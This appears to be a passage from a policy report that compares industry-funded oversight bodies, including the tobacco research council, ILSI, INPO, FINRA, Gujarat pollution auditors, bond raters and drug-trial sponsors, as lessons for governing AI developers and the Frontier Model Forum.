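Some of the International Life Sciences Institute's largest members have left. Mars, the confectionery company, announced its departure in 2018, saying it no longer wanted to take part in advocacy-led studies. Coca-Cola ended its membership about two years later. A body that people regard as a front can embarrass the companies that fund it, so a bad reputation does impose some discipline. But this discipline comes late, depends on outsiders finding a problem, and does little to undo policies that governments have already adopted.

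Companies could also resist regulation without ILSI. People interviewed for *Developing policy on sugar-sweetened beverages for children and adolescents in China* said drinks makers were still a serious obstacle to action on sugary drinks in the country. Open opposition is easier to deal with than opposition through ILSI, because officials know whose interests it represents.

### How outsiders found out

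Lawsuits against the companies exposed the Council. Lawyers obtained millions of pages of internal documents, which are now in public archives, and Kessler ordered the companies to keep publishing documents from such cases for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. In 2004 the court found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had broken its order to preserve documents and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

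The complaint that the scientific board was avoiding the question of smoking and lung cancer dates from 1958, but outsiders could not read it for decades. They might have suspected the problem earlier if they had gone through the Council's annual reports, which were not confidential, and counted the grants that tested whether cigarettes caused cancer.

Researchers and journalists studying the food companies relied on interviews, newsletters and emails. *Public Meets Private* draws on Coca-Cola's correspondence with a US government health agency, which can be obtained under freedom of information law. Internal documents can be more revealing. Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018), in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community*, found that Coca-Cola meant to present another body it funded, the Global Energy Balance Network, as an "honest broker" in the debate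 about obesity. The same documents described the network as a "weapon". No comparable document has shown that ILSI's members saw ILSI that way, so it would be unfair to assume that they did.

All these methods depend on records that outsiders can obtain. A freedom of information request can't uncover correspondence that companies keep among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings under a confidential agreement, for good security reasons, but outsiders would probably need a lawsuit or a leak to learn whether the forum's private discussions matched its public advice.

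### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The tobacco companies concealed a harm that they privately recognised, and the Council for Tobacco Research was useful to them mainly because it helped them deny that their product caused harm. Several frontier developers openly describe their models as dangerous, and the Frontier Model Forum requires its members to acknowledge the risks publicly. The Forum therefore cannot help its members deny a risk they have already admitted. People who call it a new Council for Tobacco Research ignore the Council's role in denying harm, which is the most important fact about it.

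This objection applies less to the comparison with ILSI. Food companies didn't have to hide the sugar in soft drinks, which is printed on the label, and they could benefit from a public debate about obesity as long as it was mostly about exercise. Similarly, AI companies could admit that their models are dangerous and still prefer research on some dangers over others. The Forum concentrates on what criminals and hostile states might do with a model, and as of 2020 the Partnership on AI had produced nothing on how AI helps large companies concentrate power. Both choices may have been made for reasons unrelated to the companies' interests.

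A developer can also warn of catastrophe in its published policies and still withhold the results of a test that its latest model failed. Such candour deserves some credit, because critics can hold the company to what it has said, but they cannot tell from general warnings whether the company has disclosed the result that matters for the next release.

Governments that lack expertise may find it hard to stay independent of the companies that have it. When the US National Cancer Institute wanted a less harmful cigarette, it invited tobacco companies to join the group that planned the work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that officials assumed the companies wanted safer cigarettes, knew more than the government about making them, and would have to manufacture any new design. Kessler's judgment discusses this working group in describing how the companies' joint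 enterprise operated. The officials were right that the companies knew more, and a government would be right to say the same of AI developers today. But the officials could have used that knowledge and still left the choice of research questions to people the companies did not pay.

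## Nuclear operators and stockbrokers: industries that pay for their own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power stations in the United States, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers there. In both cases, the companies being inspected pay the inspectors. Tobacco and food companies were also the only funders of the research they paid for, but that research examined a subject, whereas INPO and FINRA examine the companies themselves and can reach findings that cost those companies money. A federal agency also backs each body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for INPO and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for FINRA.

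### Why nuclear operators wanted inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, as the commission investigating the accident had recommended. The passage on INPO in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step. The operators oversee INPO, but they gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members".

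Nuclear operators pay for their own inspectors because an accident at one plant threatens all of them. A serious accident frightens the public about nuclear power in general, and politicians may respond by restricting every plant. A careful operator can therefore lose its business through the mistakes of a careless one. It has no control over the other company, but it can pay for an inspectorate that examines both of them. It then has to accept criticism of its own plant in return for knowing that somebody is watching the others.

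The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows that the threat is real. Camacho (2026) recounts in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the accident halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors, although the reactors that failed were in Japan. The operators also have a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the NRC, points out that a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect makes them insure one another.

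Shared exposure does not always make an industry honest. The finding that smoking causes cancer threatened all the cigarette companies, and they disputed it together. Running their factories better could not have removed the danger, because it came from ordinary use of the product. Nuclear operators can prevent most accidents through training, maintenance and discipline, so an inspector who finds a fault helps them protect their business.

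### What the inspectors do

INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 or so on loan from the industry, according to an interview with one of its executives, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Its teams visit each plant, watch people work, and compare what they see with standards that the operators helped to write. If they find a large enough gap, they record it as an "area for improvement", with its causes, and follow up with the plant. Between visits, INPO collects performance data and places each plant in one of four categories of monitoring. Nearly 70 per cent of plants are in the category that needs the least attention.

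INPO also gives each plant an overall rating, presents the results to the operator's senior executives, and relies on their pride to get problems fixed. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the industry's chief executives had to attend a meeting to discuss INPO's plant evaluations. An executive whose plant had done badly therefore faced peers who understood the criticism and stood to lose if nothing changed. The chairman of one utility said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant, but was less sure about one of his coal plants.

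The chair of the NRC, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are far more intrusive than anything his own agency does. He had an interest in saying so, since he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. But MIT researchers offered some support in 1998, when they modelled INPO's effect on American plants and found that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar American plants outside it.

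The result on shutdowns helps explain why operators keep paying. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Much of what makes a reactor safer also keeps it running, so a plant manager can often justify following INPO's advice on commercial grounds.

### Insurers and the NRC

Insurers have a financial reason to read INPO's evaluations. By 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited had required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insuring its nuclear plants, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. Camacho reports that insurers now use INPO's practices as a reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney claims that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary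 in name only.

The utilities that fund INPO may hope for flattering reports, but an insurer that funds it has reason to want accurate ones, because it may have to pay for the damage if a report is wrong. The insurer therefore fills part of the role that the Environmental Protection Agency has at the Health Effects Institute, although it represents its own interest rather than the public's.

The NRC relies directly on INPO for one task, accrediting the training programmes that federal rules require most operators to have. A five-person panel decides each renewal, usually every six years, and three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. INPO draws the panels from a pool that includes NRC nominees, and the NRC reviews the process each year. INPO's main board, by contrast, is made up entirely of utility chief executives. Place told Gallier that these executives expect INPO to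 be demanding.

INPO and the NRC also work together in ways that could make it awkward for either to criticise the other. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States reports to other countries on the safety of its reactors.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could do when a member did not want to listen. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board, setting out three years of warnings. The company passed it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

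INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers feared head office would overrule them if they tried. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than usual. Pate then wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by a campaign group, puts the number of shortfalls at 431. Several operators had been reading unauthorised material.

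The company's managers were defensive, so Pate wrote again. In April 1986, INPO sent a team to check on progress. That month Pate also met privately with the chief executive and chief operating officer, after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. When the inspectors came back in October, they found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987, less than five months after INPO presented those results, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the operators and improve their conduct. The engineers told the NRC about the sleeping after they failed to get Philadelphia Electric's managers to act. In the company's interviews, people later alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time,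 and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

After the shutdown, INPO pressed harder. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's approach had not fundamentally changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO lowered the rating to 5 again. When Pate asked to see the record of the company's interviews, the chief operating officer resisted, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. In his letter of January 1988, Pate objected that the company had punished operators but nobody at head office. He recommended bringing in managers from outside and asked the chief executive to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

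By the end of that month the company had hired 29 outsiders and was looking for another to lead its nuclear business. Its management accepted "full responsibility" for its inadequate response, although John Austin, who signed the covering letter, thought Pate had raised no new substantive issues. INPO probably deserves some credit for these changes, but the company's power station was closed, which gave it other reasons to make them.

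The case is good evidence that industry funding need not make inspectors timid. INPO identified weak management as the cause more than two years before the shutdown, told the people responsible, and eventually complained to their board. Its warnings still failed, as it could not close the plant. Its inspectors had also missed the worst behaviour, operators sleeping on duty, perhaps because operators stayed awake when inspectors were present.

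The government's inspectors did only slightly better. The NRC criticised Peach Bottom's managers in a June 1986 report, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November, but it ordered the shutdown only after the engineers came forward. Unlike INPO, the NRC had the power to act on what the engineers told it.

### What confidentiality costs

INPO keeps its evaluations private, so a plant manager will describe a mistake more freely to its inspectors, who will not repeat it to a newspaper or a court. INPO can then warn other plants before they make the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum's members can make much the same argument for keeping their warnings about AI models secret.

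That secrecy denied the people who lived near Peach Bottom the chance to press the company or the NRC to act sooner. In early 1986 the company's executives knew that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating, and the insurer was entitled to the report. The shutdown came more than a year later. Until then, the neighbours, who had the most to lose from an accident, could not have known about the rating unless somebody leaked it.

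Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge INPO. Outsiders can read Pate's letter because the company gave it to a government agency, which apparently released it after a freedom of information request in 1989. They mostly see such letters when something has gone badly wrong, so the public record may be unfair to INPO by leaving out warnings that worked. It may also leave out plants that INPO judged too leniently. Without a sample of ordinary reports, outsiders can't tell which omission is larger.

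INPO's confidentiality matters more if the NRC inspects less. NRC staff have proposed changes to the agency's oversight of reactors, partly in response to a presidential order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". Nieh justifies a plan for fewer inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture, but much of the evidence for that strength is in INPO's confidential files. Under the plan, the public would have fewer inspection results it can read and would rely more on INPO's confidential inspections.

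### Startups that have not joined

Shared exposure may also have less influence on companies that have not built anything yet. Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor that belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit, because INPO had designed its methods for larger plants and the NRC had not yet settled its own rules for very small ones.

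That concern is reasonable, since an inspection designed for a large conventional reactor may not suit a small one. But a startup has less to lose than an established operator with several plants, and its investors may care more about being first. If a startup has a serious accident, the established companies will suffer, whether or not the startup belongs to INPO.

Some of the newcomers will have to deal with INPO in any case. A company that licenses its reactor under the NRC's main rules must have a training programme that meets federal standards, and the industry accredits these programmes through INPO. Insurers may press for more. The gap is widest for reactors that the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises. Place told Gallier that INPO had not decided what to do about them.

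### Brokers cannot stop paying

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people who work for them. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break them. Firms that trade securities for the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot leave in protest at an investigation without giving up most of its business. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes a proposal for a similar body for AI by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind.

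FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows operating revenue of $1.66 billion, including about $991 million from regulatory fees, which depend on how much members trade and earn and on how many people and branches they have. FINRA also charges for services such as professional examinations, and other regulators pay it to do work for them. To change a fee, it must file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. These arrangements make it very difficult for one dissatisfied firm to threaten FINRA's income.

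The firms as a group have more influence. In 2025 FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to members, about twice the $74.2 million FINRA imposed in fines. *Member Firm Fee Rebate* (FINRA, 2026) attributes the surplus mainly to unexpectedly heavy trading. Returning unneeded fees is sensible for a non-profit, but FINRA could have spent the money on more investigators, and the board that decided against this includes people who run member firms.

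The board has 22 seats. Ten are for the industry, eleven are for public members and one is for FINRA's chief executive. Public members may have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation, FINRA explains. This is a much better balance than at INPO or the Frontier Model Forum, but the industry still has several ways to influence the result:

- The board itself appoints the public members, from a nominating committee's candidates, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Appoints Four Industry Leaders to Its Board of Governors*. Industry members can therefore help to choose the people who are supposed to balance them.
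- The chair, Scott Curtis, is the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage, as FINRA (2026) noted when members re-elected him to the board.
- People from member firms can sit in judgment in some disciplinary cases.

The SEC limits how far the industry can use this influence. It examines FINRA's budget, governance, pay and regulatory work. Congress's audit office examines the SEC's oversight. INPO has no comparable supervisor for most of its work.

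### Fines, suspensions and bans

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, bar a person from the industry, and order firms to repay customers. The table combines figures from FINRA's annual report for 2025 with figures for earlier years from its *Key Statistics*.

| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended | Repayments ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 | $25.2 million |
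| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 | $17.1 million |

Over these six years FINRA barred nearly 1,300 people, so it does act against the industry that pays for it, but it expelled only 20 firms. An individual broker is easier to remove than a firm with many employees and customers, and individuals are responsible for much of the misconduct. A firm can also benefit when the regulator treats misconduct as one employee's fault. Pate complained that Philadelphia Electric had blamed its operators in this way.

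FINRA enforcement has recently declined by some measures. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 per cent fewer than in 2024. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports the firm's finding that total fines would have fallen by 15 per cent without one $26 million penalty against two Robinhood companies. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

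Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is being easier on them. FINRA has also expanded a programme that lets firms correct problems informally before a formal review. That may protect customers sooner, but it leaves outsiders with fewer cases to count.

### Whether the fines are too low

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokers who fund it more than the investors it is meant to protect. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former head of FINRA's enforcement department, who thinks the fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to occasionally pay several million dollars than to obey the rules properly.

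The totals make his complaint believable. American brokers earned almost $115 billion before tax in 2025, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth*, so FINRA's fines came to about six cents for every $100 of profit. That profit includes the earnings of firms that did nothing wrong, and a fine can also damage a firm's reputation. But the money alone would do little to deter a large firm.

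FINRA replies that it sets each fine according to the facts of the case and its published guidelines. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* adds that FINRA has no target for fines, does not link pay to them, and budgets as if there would be none. It can spend the money only on certain purposes, such as technology, training and investor education. These rules address brokers' worry that FINRA might punish them to raise money, but not Warren's worry that it punishes too little.

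Small brokers have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back, as InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. These complaints could both be true if FINRA is strict with small firms and lenient with large ones, so criticism from both sides does not show that it has the balance right.

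### The label that no firm received

It can be hard to judge a regulator by its findings, as one of FINRA's newer powers shows. Under Rule 4111, which the SEC approved, FINRA can declare a firm "restricted" if the firm and its brokers have a much worse record than others of similar size. It can then make the firm set money aside so that customers who win claims against it are more likely to get paid. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* describes an annual process of several steps that starts with numerical thresholds.

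FINRA later proposed to show the label on BrokerCheck, the public database where investors can look up a broker. Cetera, a brokerage and paying member of FINRA, objected that the "immediate stigma" could cause a labelled firm to fail. FINRA sided instead with a group of investors' lawyers who wanted the information published, and the change took effect in June 2023.

Nine months later no firm carried the label, according to a search of the records of nearly 3,400 active firms by the consultancy SLCG Economic Consulting, reported in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024). Kahn adds that SLCG identified at least 13 firms it thought should have received the label in the first year, judging by customer complaints, regulatory actions, and links to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG had only public information, and it has an interest in finding bad firms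 because it often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokers. Still, differences in method seem unlikely to explain the gap between 13 firms and none.

FINRA declined to tell Rozen whether it had identified any restricted firms, saying only that the evaluation was continuing. In 2022 it had written to firms at risk, giving them a single chance to reduce their risk of the label by dismissing brokers with bad records within 30 days. Lawyers for brokers said their clients had done everything they could to stay clear of the threshold. If so, the rule may have changed behaviour without FINRA ever having to use it, which might have been a better defence.

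That would benefit customers of those firms, but perhaps not everyone, because a dismissed broker may find work at another firm. FINRA could settle much of the argument, without naming any of the firms, by publishing how many crossed the thresholds each year, how many escaped by dismissing people, and where those people went.

### Answers to the five questions

INPO and FINRA both depend on industry money, but they differ on almost everything else that the five questions cover.

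| Question | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and who can stop paying? | Nuclear operators pay. They may leave, but might then struggle to get insurance. | Brokers pay, and generally cannot stop while they deal with the public. |
| Who governs? | Chief executives of the operators | Ten industry members, eleven public members and the chief executive, under SEC oversight |
| Who chooses what to study? | INPO, using standards that the operators helped to write | FINRA, under federal law and rules that it files with the SEC |
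| Who decides what is published? | INPO and the operator. The public rarely sees a report. | FINRA publishes penalties and brokers' records, but not every step that leads to them. |
| What follows from an adverse finding? | A low rating, pressure from other chief executives, and perhaps dearer insurance | A fine, repayment, suspension, expulsion or a ban |

FINRA is clearly more independent than INPO in formal terms, with public members on its board, a government supervisor and real penalties. Yet FINRA faces louder accusations of serving its members, while the head of the NRC praises INPO for being tougher than his own agency. This is partly because critics can see and count FINRA's penalties, whereas INPO's ratings are secret. The rest of the explanation is probably what each industry wants from its inspectors.

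### When industry money was tolerable

Nuclear operators want the inspections to work, because they will all suffer if one plant fails badly. Brokers have less reason to care whether theirs work. If a small firm cheats its customers, those customers may move their savings to a larger firm, which then gains from the fraud. A scandal can damage confidence in the whole market, but most frauds do not threaten the survival of honest brokers.

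Compulsory membership makes up for some of this by securing FINRA's income, since a firm under investigation cannot threaten to leave, as a member of the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum eventually could. But it does not make brokers want strict enforcement, and they still elect some of the board. FINRA therefore needs the SEC to apply the pressure that INPO gets partly from its own members.

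INPO also needed a government agency. Philadelphia Electric had good reason to fear an accident at Peach Bottom, yet its managers resisted INPO's advice for more than two years. Shared exposure to the consequences of an accident led the other operators to support an inspectorate, but only the NRC's order made Philadelphia Electric listen. An industry body of this kind may therefore weaken when its government regulator does, even if its own staff and budget stay the same.

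Insurance helps by making bad conduct more expensive before anything goes wrong, but only if insurers see the inspectors' reports and can refuse cover or charge more. It also covers only the losses an insurer has agreed to pay, which may be much smaller than the harm to the public.

AI developers resemble both industries. A disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, as an accident can for nuclear operators. But they also compete for the same customers, so a less serious failure might send business to a rival, as it can among brokers. They probably share more risk from the catastrophes they all say they fear than from everyday harms such as bad advice or lost privacy.

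Strong shared exposure gives companies good reason to pay for honest inspections, but it also gives them a reason to keep bad results from the public. The operators that wanted Peach Bottom to improve would also have suffered if newspapers had published its rating.

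## Does it matter who pays? Evidence from pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials

The histories of INPO and FINRA cannot show how much the source of their money matters, because the two bodies also have different powers, boards and industries, and any of these might explain why one seems stricter. To isolate the effect of payment, a researcher has to change how examiners are paid while keeping as much else as possible the same. Four economists came close to this with pollution auditors in India. Some research on bond ratings and drug trials is nearly as useful, because it compares people who worked for different payers but rated the same bonds or tested the same drugs.

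### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in this experiment normally chooses and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The High Court of Gujarat, which created the scheme, included safeguards. Audit teams must have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

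Plants, auditors and the regulator all admitted that these safeguards did not produce reliable audits. Plants that still bought their own audits during the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. At the lower price, some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system as a control group. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made four changes:

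1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

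Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the control group, whose auditors had not been told to expect it. Those auditors' underreporting was clearest for particles from factory boilers, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported 73 per cent of the control plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 per cent as above it. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

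The auditors were evidently making up figures and choosing ones that would not attract attention. Their readings clustered just under the limit, while the colleges' readings did not. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure near the limit was cheaper than measuring.

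Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors in the treatment group still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14 per cent.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked in both groups at the same time, so the economists could compare the same firm's reports in each group. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. A code of ethics or careful checks of auditors' character would probably have achieved much less.

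### Whether the plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, a survey of all the plants found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

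The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely took strong action over small breaches. It threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where the reading was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing changed behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to punish what auditors found, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report and so had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

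### Which change made the difference

The economists tested their four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show that payment by the polluter, on its own, caused the false reports. The higher fee, the rechecks or the plants' loss of the right to choose an auditor may have mattered more.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and still invent figures. Rechecks would be weaker if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

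Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the control group, just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. But the economists did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time. The bonus also cannot explain the whole improvement, because auditors in the treatment group had already reported higher readings in the first year, when accuracy did not affect their pay.

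The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test what happens when an industry fills the pool, as it does under a levy. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have persuaded the colleges to cover for them. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mainly from lower pollution. It would probably have been worthwhile even if those figures were fairly inaccurate.

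### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond is a loan from investors to a company or government, called the issuer. Rating agencies grade how likely the issuer is to repay it. The two major agencies, Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the period from 1970 to 1974, when issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. In 1974, S&P began charging issuers too. If both agencies had then raised their ratings, the reason might have been a stronger economy or safer borrowers. But if only S&P raised them, the most likely explanation is the change in who paid it, since both agencies rated the same bonds.

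Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The average rise was equivalent to about one bond in five moving up a whole rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

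S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to earn it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade because their credit was weaker. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have favoured these bonds, but an agency trying to please its most valuable new customers would have had good reason to favour them. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in more recent data. It compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and the gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

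However, higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and finds that once issuers paid them, the agencies became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to be more profitable later. The paper's explanation is that a company tells an agency more when the two have a contract. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it knew too little.

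Both explanations are probably partly right. It is hard to see how agencies could have become better at predicting defaults just by flattering issuers. But better information does not easily explain why the rating increases went to bonds with higher expected fees, unless their issuers also had the most to disclose. Companies may also have shared good news more readily than bad. A company that hires its own examiner may therefore get one that knows more about it but also judges it more leniently.

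### Choosing the rater

An issuer that pays for a rating can usually choose which agencies to hire, and sometimes when the public sees the result. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that issuers often delay a less favourable rating until after they have sold the bond. The signs that issuers shopped for favourable ratings were strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. If this applies elsewhere, examiners of new and poorly understood products have more room to be lenient than examiners of simple ones.

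Rating agencies can gain from higher ratings too. Moody's and Fitch once recalibrated some of their ratings, which gave their clients better grades and lower borrowing costs. According to *Do rating agencies benefit*, the two agencies then earned higher fees and gained market share. Even if they recalibrated for good technical reasons, they will have noticed that their income rose afterwards.

Investors were at least partly aware of the inflation. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, and Kronlund found that investors demanded higher interest on them. But even with money at stake and a long record of defaults to learn from, investors could not always protect themselves. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government for having contributed to the financial crisis by inflating the ratings of mortgage securities. Someone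 judging an AI safety standard has much less evidence to work with than a bond investor.

Charging investors again would not make the agencies neutral either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Financial regulations make some investors set aside more capital when they hold bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a risky bond for its high return benefits from a generous rating, just as the issuer does. Changing who pays helps only if the new payer wants a different result from the old one, or has no way to reward the result it wants.

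### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug trials provide many more cases to compare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, brought together 75 papers comparing drug and medical device trials by sponsor. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

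Cochrane expressed the difference as a risk ratio, the likelihood of a favourable outcome in industry-sponsored trials divided by the likelihood in other trials. The ratio was 1.27 for results on how well a product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 out of 100 other trials had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

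Cochrane checked whether companies run worse trials than other funders and found no difference in how the trials assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected which outcomes to report. Industry trials did better at blinding, which means preventing people from knowing who is receiving which treatment. A company has the money to run a trial well, and regulators and journals will look for mistakes.

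These checks miss some of a sponsor's advantages. A company can test its drug against a weak rival, or against a good one at too low a dose, and then conduct the trial perfectly. It can also decide not to publish a disappointing trial. These decisions come before or after the work that a quality checklist covers. The tobacco companies' choice of what the Council for Tobacco Research would study also fell outside that work. A sponsor can benefit from how conclusions are worded, too. In six papers that compared trials' conclusions with their results, the two agreed less often in industry-sponsored trials than in other trials.

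Sponsorship may also look more harmful than it is, because companies probably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. ScienceBlog gives the example of Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are very few, but Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509. A drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*.

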